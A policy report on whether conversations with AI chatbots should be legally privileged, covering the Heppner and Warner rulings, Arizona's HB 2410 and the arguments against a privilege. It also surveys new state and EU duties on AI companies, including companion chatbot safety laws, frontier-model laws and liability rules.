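OpenAI has its own reasons to want a privilege. In November 2025 the court in the *Times* copyright case ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations, most of them from people with no connection to the dispute. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of ChatGPT's exchanges with the 18-year-old who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had fought to keep the logs secret (Owen,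 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Secrecy would have served both OpenAI and its users in the copyright case, but mainly OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### What a workable privilege has to settle

*AI Privilege*, a short paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, lists the choices lawmakers would face, including which conversations to protect. A rule for every chat would cover recipes and computer code, while a rule for legal, medical and therapeutic chats would leave judges to sort out conversations that move from a medical question to a legal one. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether chatbots' stored memories of past chats and AI agents' records of their actions count as conversations.

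The privilege would presumably belong to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. It is less clear whether the AI company should be able to assert it on the user's behalf. If it could, OpenAI might have invoked the Tumbler Ridge shooter's privilege against the victims' families.

Hiding chats from a court is also hard to justify while the company that holds them reads them to train its models or sell advertising. The paper suggests that a credible privilege might have to prevent providers from reading protected chats, through law or product design.

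Altman's plan includes exceptions to the privilege. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and people would review the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life or a possible massive cyberattack. Prosecutors would want broader exceptions. Law professors Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that courts should protect some chats, but they also think prosecutors should be able to use the ChatGPT prompts of a suspect in recent Florida shootings who asked how to conceal the crime.

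### *Heppner*

Courts began answering some of these questions in February 2026 by applying existing rules. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a grand jury investigation. Without prompting from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

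The attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that Heppner's chats with Claude failed at least two of these three requirements, and probably all of them. Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff thought enough to settle the matter. The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the third requirement a closer question, but concluded that Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice, which Claude disclaims giving. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have counted as their agent. He added that any privileged information Heppner typed into Claude lost its protection.

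Heppner also claimed work product protection. Work product is material prepared for a lawsuit or trial, such as notes on strategy or a summary of the evidence. Courts usually don't let the other side demand it, so that each side can prepare in private. In federal civil cases, the other side can obtain it by showing a substantial need and an inability to get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, though courts almost never order disclosure of a lawyer's own mental impressions. Work product protection doesn't depend on confiding in someone, so it should fit chatbots more easily than attorney-client privilege does. But Rakoff refused it on the ground that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking and Heppner had acted on his own.

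The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several situations the ruling left open: a lawyer's own use of AI, a client's use of AI at a lawyer's direction, use of a tool that is not open to the public, and use of a provider with a stricter privacy policy. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) advises businesses to have lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters.

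### Litigants without lawyers

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Detroit reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself, and Patti ruled that the material the defendant sought about her use of AI tools was work product. He did not rule on attorney-client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). Sharing work product forfeits the protection mainly when it reaches an adversary, and Patti reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so typing work product into one does not disclose it to an adversary.

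In March a federal court in Colorado took the same view in *Morgan v. V2X*, another civil case with a self-represented plaintiff. Roth and Wexler say its ruling on work product was arguably dictum, meaning that the decision did not require it. The defendant had asked only for the name of the plaintiff's AI program, to check whether the program would keep the defendant's information confidential.

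A New York state judge later quashed a subpoena for a self-represented defendant's prompts and ChatGPT's answers (Mealey's, *N.Y. Justice Finds Pro Se Defendant's AI Use Falls Under Litigation Privilege*). A Texas court protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes (Gil, 2026, *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*).

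| Case | Did the user have a lawyer? | How the other side sought the material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal, February 2026 | Yes | Search of his home | Not protected |
| *Warner*, federal, February 2026 | No | Pretrial demand in a civil suit | Protected as work product |
| *Morgan*, federal, March 2026 | No | Pretrial demand in a civil suit | Protected as work product, perhaps in dictum |
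| New York state case | No | Subpoena | Subpoena quashed |
| *Kim*, federal, June 2026 | Yes | Warrant served on OpenAI | Challenge to the warrant denied |

Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split. The rulings differ partly because the facts do, since litigants without lawyers have to do a lawyer's preparation themselves, while Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers. But the judges also disagree about the law. The federal civil rule protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", which covers a party's own notes. Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong to read the doctrine as a protection for lawyers alone. The criminal rule also mentions documents the defendant made, but Rakoff held that it limits only what prosecutors can demand before trial, and agents had seized Heppner's documents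 under a warrant.

That disagreement predates chatbots. A federal appeals court held in 1981 that material a client prepares is never work product, and a judge in Alabama followed it in 2017 in the case of a defendant who had emailed himself notes for his lawyers. None of the judges in the AI cases wrote a rule for AI alone, so their rulings extend an old category to AI. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* likewise finds that courts have so far neither expanded nor contracted the existing protections.

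In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors sought the defendant's chats from OpenAI through a warrant. His lawyers asked Judge Lorna Schofield to block it, arguing that the results would reveal his privileged communications with them. On June 15, 2026, she told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided (Inner City Press, 2026), and she denied the request a week later. Judges uniformly refuse to block such warrants in advance on privilege grounds, so her decision gives little indication of whether the chats are privileged. A defendant can still claim privilege after the seizure to limit what investigators may read.

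No appeals court appears to have ruled on these questions by early December 2026. Trial judges keep applying other existing rules to AI, sometimes to the user's disadvantage. In one recent case, an expert witness's team used AI prompts to pick documents for her review, and nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. The judge held that she had to disclose them because they were part of the basis for her opinions (Twigger (2026), in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*).

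### The critics of *Heppner*

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, argue that Rakoff mistook a machine for a person. They say a client who types into Claude has told nobody anything. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff against them. Roth and Wexler also reject comparing a chatbot to a notepad, because people consult a chatbot to learn things they did not know, as they would consult an expert. If privilege required only that chats be confidential and about legal advice, idle questions would get nearly absolute secrecy.

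Roth and Wexler start instead from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to conversations with an accountant whose help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the lawyer's advice. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter, and saw no difference between an interpreter the lawyer supplies and one the client brings. Roth and Wexler conclude that a client's chats with an AI should be privileged on the same terms, whether or not a lawyer suggested them. Under this approach, privilege could cover a defendant who needed a chatbot to organize his story for an overworked public defender, but usually not someone who wanted a second opinion.

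This argument is better than the notepad one, but it would probably protect few people at first. Another appeals court has required the outsider's help to be "nearly indispensable", and in the classic cases the outsider had a skill the lawyer lacked, while an overworked lawyer mainly lacks time. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost under their test too. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) raises concerns about defendants who rely on AI translators. The argument would be most useful to them, since the translator does the same job as *Kovel*'s interpreter.

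### Arizona's bill

Arizona Representative Alexander Kolodin, a Republican and a practicing lawyer, introduced House Bill 2410 on January 20, 2026, with three other Republicans and a Democrat as cosponsors. Its single operative sentence would have extended the existing privileges for conversations with professionals to conversations with an AI.

The House committee on AI heard the bill on February 12, two days after Rakoff's ruling from the bench, and approved it 6 to 0. Kolodin told members that people get the best legal or medical help only if they can describe everything, including what they may have done wrong. He also said that a part-time legislature could not keep up with AI, and that the bill would give the courts a chance to develop the law (Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*). The full House passed it 53 to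 4 on February 23. The Senate Judiciary Committee held the bill on March 11 without a vote, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead from June 14.

Kolodin's one sentence left most of the hard choices to judges. It used existing privileges to define which conversations were protected, and might have carried over some of their exceptions. Arizona's behavioral health privilege, for example, does not apply when a client's condition indicates a clear and imminent danger, so a judge could have withheld protection from an AI chat that indicated a similar danger. But the bill did not restrict what providers could do with chats, so Rakoff's objection based on Anthropic's privacy policy would have come up again. If judges had to treat the chatbot as a human professional who reserved the right to study a client's secrets and pass them on, the bill would have protected almost nothing said to an ordinary consumer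 chatbot. If they ignored the policy, the bill would have kept courts from seeing chats that the company could still read and reuse.

No other state appears to have considered a similar bill, and no legislator seems to have filed one early for the 2027 sessions. The lack of early filings means little so far, because Kolodin's own text first appeared in mid-January.

### The case against any AI privilege

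The fullest case against such a privilege is Robbins's *Against an AI Privilege* (November 2025), which Rakoff quoted. Robbins argues that every recognized privilege has four features: a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, communications made for the protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. He thinks conversations with AI lack all four. He notes that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, though they can do an accountant's sums. He also warns that litigants would pass damaging material through a chatbot to hide it, and that the secrecy would mainly shield AI companies from scrutiny.

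The strongest of these points is that a privilege may bring little benefit, since users already confide in chatbots without one. Supporters can answer that many users do not know the risk of disclosure, and that rulings like *Heppner* may teach them to hold back. Nobody seems to have measured whether such rulings have this effect.

His objection about duty is easier to meet, because a legislature could impose one on providers. Robbins wants statutes for sensitive uses such as mental health support. They would limit how long companies keep chats and what they do with them, require independent audits, and give courts access in emergencies and serious cases. He would also let regulators punish companies that falsely advertise chats as privileged. Such a statute would give providers an enforceable duty, but not a human relationship with users. Robbins would still let judges see the chats, using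 redactions or private review to limit exposure.

Roth and Wexler give the main reply on whether a privilege is needed. San Francisco's public defenders recently risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases, and some people accused of minor crimes have no lawyer at all. If prosecutors can read such a defendant's planning with an AI before trial, he loses a protection that a richer defendant's lawyer would have for the same prompts. This argument supports protecting preparation for court, which the work-product doctrine can largely do already, but it gives little support to a general privilege for people who talk to a chatbot about their health or marriage.

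Robbins and his critics also disagree about who should act. Roth and Wexler note that any federal trial judge could create an AI privilege under Rule 501, if convinced that its benefits outweigh the loss of evidence. Robbins wants courts to hold back, because *Jaffee* drew on near-unanimous state law but no state has an AI privilege.

### Chats that the company cannot read

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that engineering may protect users sooner than law will. A model can run on the user's own device, or in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that processes data without letting the operator see it. If the provider keeps no readable copy, it can't give one to a court. Google similarly moved location histories onto users' phones in 2025.

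A sealed system would have helped Kim more than Heppner. Prosecutors asked OpenAI for Kim's chats, but the FBI took Heppner's documents from his home, where Anthropic could not have protected them through any design choice. A sealed system would also weaken Rakoff's argument that chats are not confidential, but not his main argument, that Claude is not a lawyer. A company can also later drop a safeguard it adopted voluntarily.

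Sealing chats also conflicts with monitoring them for danger. Newman (2026) reports in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets* that privacy experts and an OpenAI data protection officer debated AI privilege on a panel in May 2026, after the Canadian shooting and a weapons raid in France. Altman has promised both privacy from OpenAI's own employees and human review of the gravest threats. Automated checks could in principle run inside the sealed system, but a person can review a chat only if some of it leaves that system. A court can then order the company to hand that part over.

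## New duties for AI companies, 2021 to 2026

Twelve states have put safety duties on the companies behind companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner and remember earlier conversations. Ten of those states acted in 2026. No state has made conversations with an AI privileged. Proposals to regulate AI companies have advanced much further than proposals to give users a privilege or AI systems a legal status, although most of the bills still fail.

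### How many AI bills become law

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,136 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions, of which states had enacted 136 by November (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Only 26 of those laws put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. The final figures, in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, are slightly higher, at 1,208 bills, 144 laws, and 28 laws with duties for companies.

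About 12 percent of the bills became law, roughly the rate for all Arizona bills in 2026. In 2024 the rate was 16 percent, with 99 laws from 634 bills. Over the next year, the number of AI bills nearly doubled, but the number that became law rose only 45 percent.

Most of the 2025 laws put no duties on AI companies. The largest group, 67 of the 144, deals with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and mostly targets the people who make or spread them. Another 22 bind only government agencies, and 27 impose no duties at all, such as laws that set up a study committee.

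A forecaster's starting estimate of the chance that a bill to regulate AI companies will pass should be nearer to 9 percent than to 2 percent. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that about 9 percent of 210 bills in 42 states that could affect AI businesses became law. The 2 percent figure comes from dividing 28 by 1,208, but most of those 1,208 bills had a purpose other than regulating AI companies.

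Figures for 2026 are still incomplete. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the number of bills at 1,200 by March. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen's center at New York University counts more broadly than MultiState (159 laws for all of 2025), so the two series should not be mixed.

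Counting bills by year does not show how long an idea takes to succeed. The table dates four of the main proposals.

| Duty | First formal proposal | First recognition | Time taken | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | January 2025, New York budget bill | May 2025, New York | under 4 months | new |
| Safety of the most capable models, United States | February 2024, California bill | September 2025, California | almost 20 months | new |
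| Care against algorithmic discrimination | April 2019, bill in Congress | May 2024, Colorado | 5 years | new |
| Product liability for software, European Union | September 2022, Commission proposal | October 2024, directive | 25 months | extended |

### Chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a role-playing app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. By early 2026 there were 13 such cases, most brought by parents. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many chatbot bills mirrored the complaints, which described apps that fostered emotional dependence and did not check users' ages. Legislators had often acted on shield laws only after a defeat in court, but these lawsuits led them to act before any jury reached a verdict.

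New York acted first on AI companions. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rule in her January 2025 budget, and it became law that May. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine and have a protocol for users who express thoughts of self-harm. California's law followed in October. It also requires reminders every three hours for minors and measures against sexual content, and it lets injured users sue.

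Washington and Oregon then enacted companion chatbot laws in March 2026 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Idaho followed within days of Oregon. Nebraska's governor signed its law on April 14 (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026).

| By | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | New York, California | 2 |
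| Mid-April 2026 | Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska | 6 |
| End of June 2026 | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | 11 |
| September 1, 2026 | Hawaii | 12 |

The June total comes from *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) and the September total from *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). No thirteenth state appears to have enacted such a law by early December. Other counts are broader. Babwah Brennen finds 14 states in 2026 alone by including similar laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts five for 2025 by including narrower statutes in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

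Ten of the 48 states without a companion chatbot law at the start of 2026 passed one during the year, or 21 percent. That is at least four times the usual annual rate for statutes that spread from state to state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. About one in ten of those bills became law, but about one in three of those states enacted at least one.

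Both parties supported the idea. Democrats introduced 53 percent of the bills that the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking early in the year and Republicans 46 percent, and by Babwah Brennen's count eight of the 14 states that acted were under full Republican control. The parties disagree about details, and Republican bills more often require strict age checks and parental supervision. Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a chatbot bill around midyear, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

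All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, and nearly all add protections for minors. They differ more in which chatbots they cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate almost any public chatbot that mainly simulates human conversation. California, Connecticut and Washington cover systems capable of sustaining a relationship, which Eichen and Leong think will include many general-purpose chatbots. The other five states cover only products designed for companionship. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have nearly identical penalties, capped at $500,000 per company, which suggests that their legislators worked from a common text. Colorado treats each output as a separate violation, with a penalty of $5,000 each and no cap per company.

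The duties have quickly become stricter. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum observed that no bill would limit the length of chatbot sessions. California enacted such limits in September (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The state also required companies to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and to undergo independent audits.

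New York's second law, which Hochul signed in the last week of October, goes furthest in regulating what a chatbot may do. Senator Kristen Gonzalez had introduced the bill on January 27 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, companies may not offer certain features to anyone under 18 or anyone whose age they have not confirmed. A chatbot may not tell a child that it is alive, claim a romantic relationship, flatter the child to prolong the conversation, or urge the child to keep secrets from parents (Gioino, *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, 2026). Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and the state can order a company to destroy AI models that it trained on unlawfully collected data.

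The main legal objection is that these laws regulate speech. Mandatory reminders require companies to say something, and a ban on flattery restricts what a chatbot may output. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A court could strike down some of these provisions and leave the disclosure rules in place, so the count of twelve states is more likely to hold for the basic duties than for the newest ones.

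By the wording test, the chatbot duties are a new category. Legislators could pass them quickly partly because they relied mostly on familiar enforcement methods. In nine of the twelve states, only the attorney general can sue.

### Developers of the most capable models

Lawmakers call the most capable AI systems frontier models. Only a few companies can afford to build them. The proposed duties are meant to prevent disasters, such as someone attacking a power grid with a model's help.

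The European Union was first to regulate AI companies. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared, and the EU adopted the act in 2024. Since August 2025, the act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Many AI companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for anything dangerous. Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

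SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from its internal use of its models. The law does not specify how safe a model must be. Wiener gave up much of the original duty to get the law passed, as the Texas sponsors of a reporter's privilege had done.

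New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar plans. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes. It also reports that developers must report threatening incidents within 72 hours and pay fees to a new state office.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires outside auditors to check large developers every year from 2028, which restores some of the strength that California had given up. OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but endorsed this one, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI called the process a sort of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Connecticut passed only one part of the package, protection for employees of frontier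 developers who report dangers.

Two of the other 49 states followed California within 14 months, a rate of about 3.5 percent of the remaining states a year, which is typical for a statute that spreads. Democrats control all three states, so the laws may not spread beyond states the party controls. That limit would matter less than it did for earlier laws, because a developer cannot easily build separate models for Illinois and Indiana, and three states can therefore change a company's conduct everywhere.

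No federal law imposes these duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which no state requires.

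### Discrimination by algorithm

A computer system can discriminate without anyone intending it. For example, a lender's software might never see an applicant's race but rely on a ZIP code that largely reveals it. In April 2019 members of Congress proposed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required large companies to check their automated systems for bias, but Congress has never passed it. In 2021 Colorado barred insurers from using data or algorithms that discriminate unfairly, and New York City required bias audits of hiring software.

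Colorado adopted a general duty of care in May 2024, five weeks after the bill was introduced. The act covered AI systems that help decide matters such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Businesses also had to document the effects of the systems they used, and developers had to publish reports on the risks.

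Governor Jared Polis signed the act and, in an accompanying letter, urged legislators to rework it and said he would prefer a federal standard. Legislators could not agree on changes at a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026. Before that date they revised it, "significantly scaling back its scope," in Babwah Brennen's words. The original duty therefore seems never to have bound anybody, unlike Oregon's ownership right in genetic data, which took effect before it was repealed.

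No other state has adopted a comparable general duty. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Connecticut's Senate passed a version that sponsors had cut back to little more than disclosure requirements, but it still failed. Of the 2025 bills on high-risk or automated decisions that Gluck and colleagues tracked, 19 never got past introduction and only five advanced beyond one chamber. Babwah Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such proposals in 2026.

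Opponents argued that discrimination is already illegal everywhere, so a general duty of care would only add paperwork and drive AI companies away. Supporters replied that people can't easily use their rights against discrimination when they don't know that a machine judged them. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but it does not by itself justify a general duty of care. Legislatures have mostly enacted disclosure requirements. They have also been more willing to extend existing bans on discrimination than to create the general duty. A 2024 Illinois law forbids employers to discriminate through predictive software, including by using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race. Texas barred intentional discrimination with AI in 2025, but provided that unequal results alone do not prove intent.

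### Liability for harm

A person injured by an AI system can also sue under general liability law, but may struggle to prove what went wrong inside the system. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to deal with this. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing for negligence by letting judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The other proposal revised the Product Liability Directive of 1985, Europe's strict product liability law.

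The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The EU adopted the revised directive in October 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law.

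The European Commission gave up on the AI Liability Directive in February 2025, saying that it foresaw no agreement. Critics had argued that the revised product liability rules and the AI Act made it unnecessary. They were partly right, but product liability covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and does not help a person whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan. The EU extended an old category, product liability, but did not pass special liability rules for AI, much as copyright prevailed over a special right in software.

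Strict product liability spread through the US states decades ago, but it applies only to products, and judges have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2020 another federal appeals court held that the algorithm New Jersey used to advise judges on releasing defendants was not a product either.

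Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death raised the question for chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims go forward. She treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

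A trial judge's preliminary ruling does not count as recognition, though it came only seven months after Garcia sued. If other judges follow it, the outcome of later cases will depend largely on how they separate design from content. A plaintiff can call it a design defect when a chatbot claims to be human or tries to keep a user talking, because the company chose that behavior, even though it reaches the user as words. A defendant can answer that this reasoning would make nearly any sentence a defect. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2025 that would settle the question by declaring AI systems products, but Congress has not passed it.

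States have meanwhile relied on older law. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes. Hayden lists Utah and California among the states that bar the defense that an AI acted autonomously.

### The federal effort to override state laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration argue that differing state rules will slow American AI development. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill but failed in December.

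President Trump then signed the executive order of December 11, 2025. It called for a task force to challenge state laws and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In March 2026 the White House published the policies it wanted in a single national standard, but Congress has not enacted one.

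The pressure may still have discouraged some legislatures. Babwah Brennen found that 29 states had enacted an AI law by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even years, which could explain up to four states of the ten-state drop. States with more broadband money at stake were not clearly less likely to pass a law. Those without a new AI law stood to lose an average of $921 million, compared with $742 million for those with one, but adding California to the second group reversed the comparison. Party also made little difference. An AI law had passed in 61 percent of states under full Republican control and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

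The order may have had more effect on which laws states passed. Its proposal for Congress to override state laws exempted child safety and data centers, two of the busiest subjects of 2026. Legislators could therefore present chatbot bills as child protection, while general duties on discrimination and frontier models were not exempt. The evidence for this effect is weak, because teenage suicides and rising electricity bills would have pushed legislators toward the same subjects anyway, and Colorado's governor wanted to rewrite his state's act long before the order.

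Critics of state regulation also exaggerate its extent. Sacks spoke of fifty states going in fifty directions, but Hayden, who writes for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, examined 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, put specific duties on AI companies. The wave of laws in 2026 makes that figure out of date, and CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complains that definitions and enforcement now vary from state to state. The chatbot laws support both sides because they impose the same basic duties but differ on which products they cover.

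Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) advises businesses that federal preemption is unlikely in the near term. The three frontier bills now before Congress are consistent with this forecast, because none would override stronger state laws.

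## What separated adopted proposals from rejected ones

Legislatures and courts have recognized 18 of the 28 proposals in the table below. They refused seven, four states barred one in advance, and two are still open.

Each idea counts once, however many bills or states it went through, so the failed federal shield bills fall under the reporter's privilege. Proposals to the European Union and to international bodies count separately. The two professional privileges had nothing to do with a new technology, but the count includes them because supporters of an AI privilege want to copy them. It leaves out lotteries, library records and exceptions to at-will employment, which were not responses to a new technology, and a privilege for search queries, which nobody formally proposed.

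| Proposal | First formal proposal | First recognition | Spread | Outcome | Main backer | Main opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph privilege | by 1870, court claim | none | none | refused | telegraph users | grand juries, Congress |
| Reporter's privilege | 1880s, court claim | 1896, Maryland | 43 states by statute | created | the press | prosecutors |
| Right to privacy | 1890, court claim | 1903, New York | nearly all states | created | lawyers, people in advertisements | advertisers, newspapers |
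| Strict product liability | 1944, judge's opinion | 1963, California | most states | created | professors, judges | manufacturers |
| Therapist's privilege | not known | about 1950 | all states | created | therapists | none organized |
| Copyright in software, U.S. | 1964, Copyright Office | 1980, Congress | most countries | extended | computer makers | a few scholars |
| Computer crime | 1977, bill in Congress | 1978, Florida | all states | created | legislators | none organized |
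| Special right in software | 1978, WIPO | none | none | refused | professors, some officials | U.S. government and companies |
| Chip designs | 1978, House bill | 1984, Congress | most countries | created | chip makers | publishers, over its form |
| Database right, EU | 1992, Commission | 1996, directive | all members | created | Commission, publishers | none strong |
| Ownership of genetic data | not known | 1992, Florida | 5 states | created | privacy advocates | drug companies, researchers |
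| Database right, U.S. | 1996, House bill | none | none | refused | large publishers | libraries, data users |
| Electronic contracts | 1999, uniform act | 1999, California | 49 states | extended | online businesses | none strong |
| Software contract law | 1999, uniform act | 2000, Virginia | 2 states | created | software companies | consumer groups, libraries |
| Breach notification | 2002, California bill | 2002, California | all states | created | legislators | none strong |
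| AI personhood | 2016, EU draft report | none | barred in 4 states | barred | a parliamentary committee | robotics and law experts |
| Data producer's right, EU | 2017, Commission | none | none | refused | Commission | researchers, business users |
| AI as inventor | 2018, patent filings | none | none | refused | Stephen Thaler | patent offices |
| Companies run by software | 2018, Vermont bill | 2018, Vermont | 4 states | extended | blockchain promoters | none strong |
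| Data access and deletion, U.S. states | 2018, ballot measure | 2018, California | 19 states | created | Alastair Mactaggart | technology companies |
| Ownership of personal data, U.S. | 2019, Senate bill | none | none | refused | a few politicians | privacy scholars |
| Care against algorithmic discrimination | 2019, bill in Congress | 2024, Colorado | 1 state, since cut back | created | legislators | AI companies |
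| Product liability for software, EU | 2022, Commission | 2024, directive | all members | extended | Commission | none strong |
| Special AI liability rules, EU | 2022, Commission | none | none | refused | Commission | critics who thought them redundant |
| Duties for frontier developers, U.S. | 2024, California bill | 2025, California | 3 states | created | legislators | AI companies |
| Chatbots as products, U.S. | 2024, lawsuit | none | none | open (censored at 2 years) | parents, consumer groups | AI companies |
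| Chatbot safety duties | 2025, New York bill | 2025, New York | 12 states | created | parents, both parties | technology companies |
| Privilege for AI conversations | 2026, Arizona bill | none | none | open (censored at 10 months) | OpenAI, an Arizona legislator | law professors |

The right to privacy dates from 1890 because an actress sued in New York that year over a photograph of her on stage. Warren and Brandeis cited the case in their article "The Right to Privacy."

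For the 16 of 18 successes with a known starting date, the median wait for first recognition was about two years. That figure understates the wait a sponsor can expect, because it leaves out every failure. Of the 26 proposals with a known starting date, successful or not, only half had won recognition after about ten years.

The median time to adoption was about 12 years for adopted proposals that began before 1990 and under a year for those that began later. Much of that difference is probably due to censoring, because recent proposals that will take longer to be adopted currently look like rejections.

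An idea's first recognition doesn't guarantee that it will spread. Fourteen of the adopted ideas were taken up state by state in the US, and seven of them reached half the states. Five of the other seven began in 2018 or later, so they may still reach that mark.

### Backers and opponents

Organized industries or professions with a drafted text backed nine of the 26 settled proposals, and eight of the nine were adopted. The successful backers were reporters, therapists, computer makers, chip makers, European publishers, online businesses, sellers of software licenses and blockchain promoters. American database publishers failed because the libraries and companies that reused their data had also organized. Of the 17 proposals without such a backer, ten were adopted, including the right to privacy and strict product liability.

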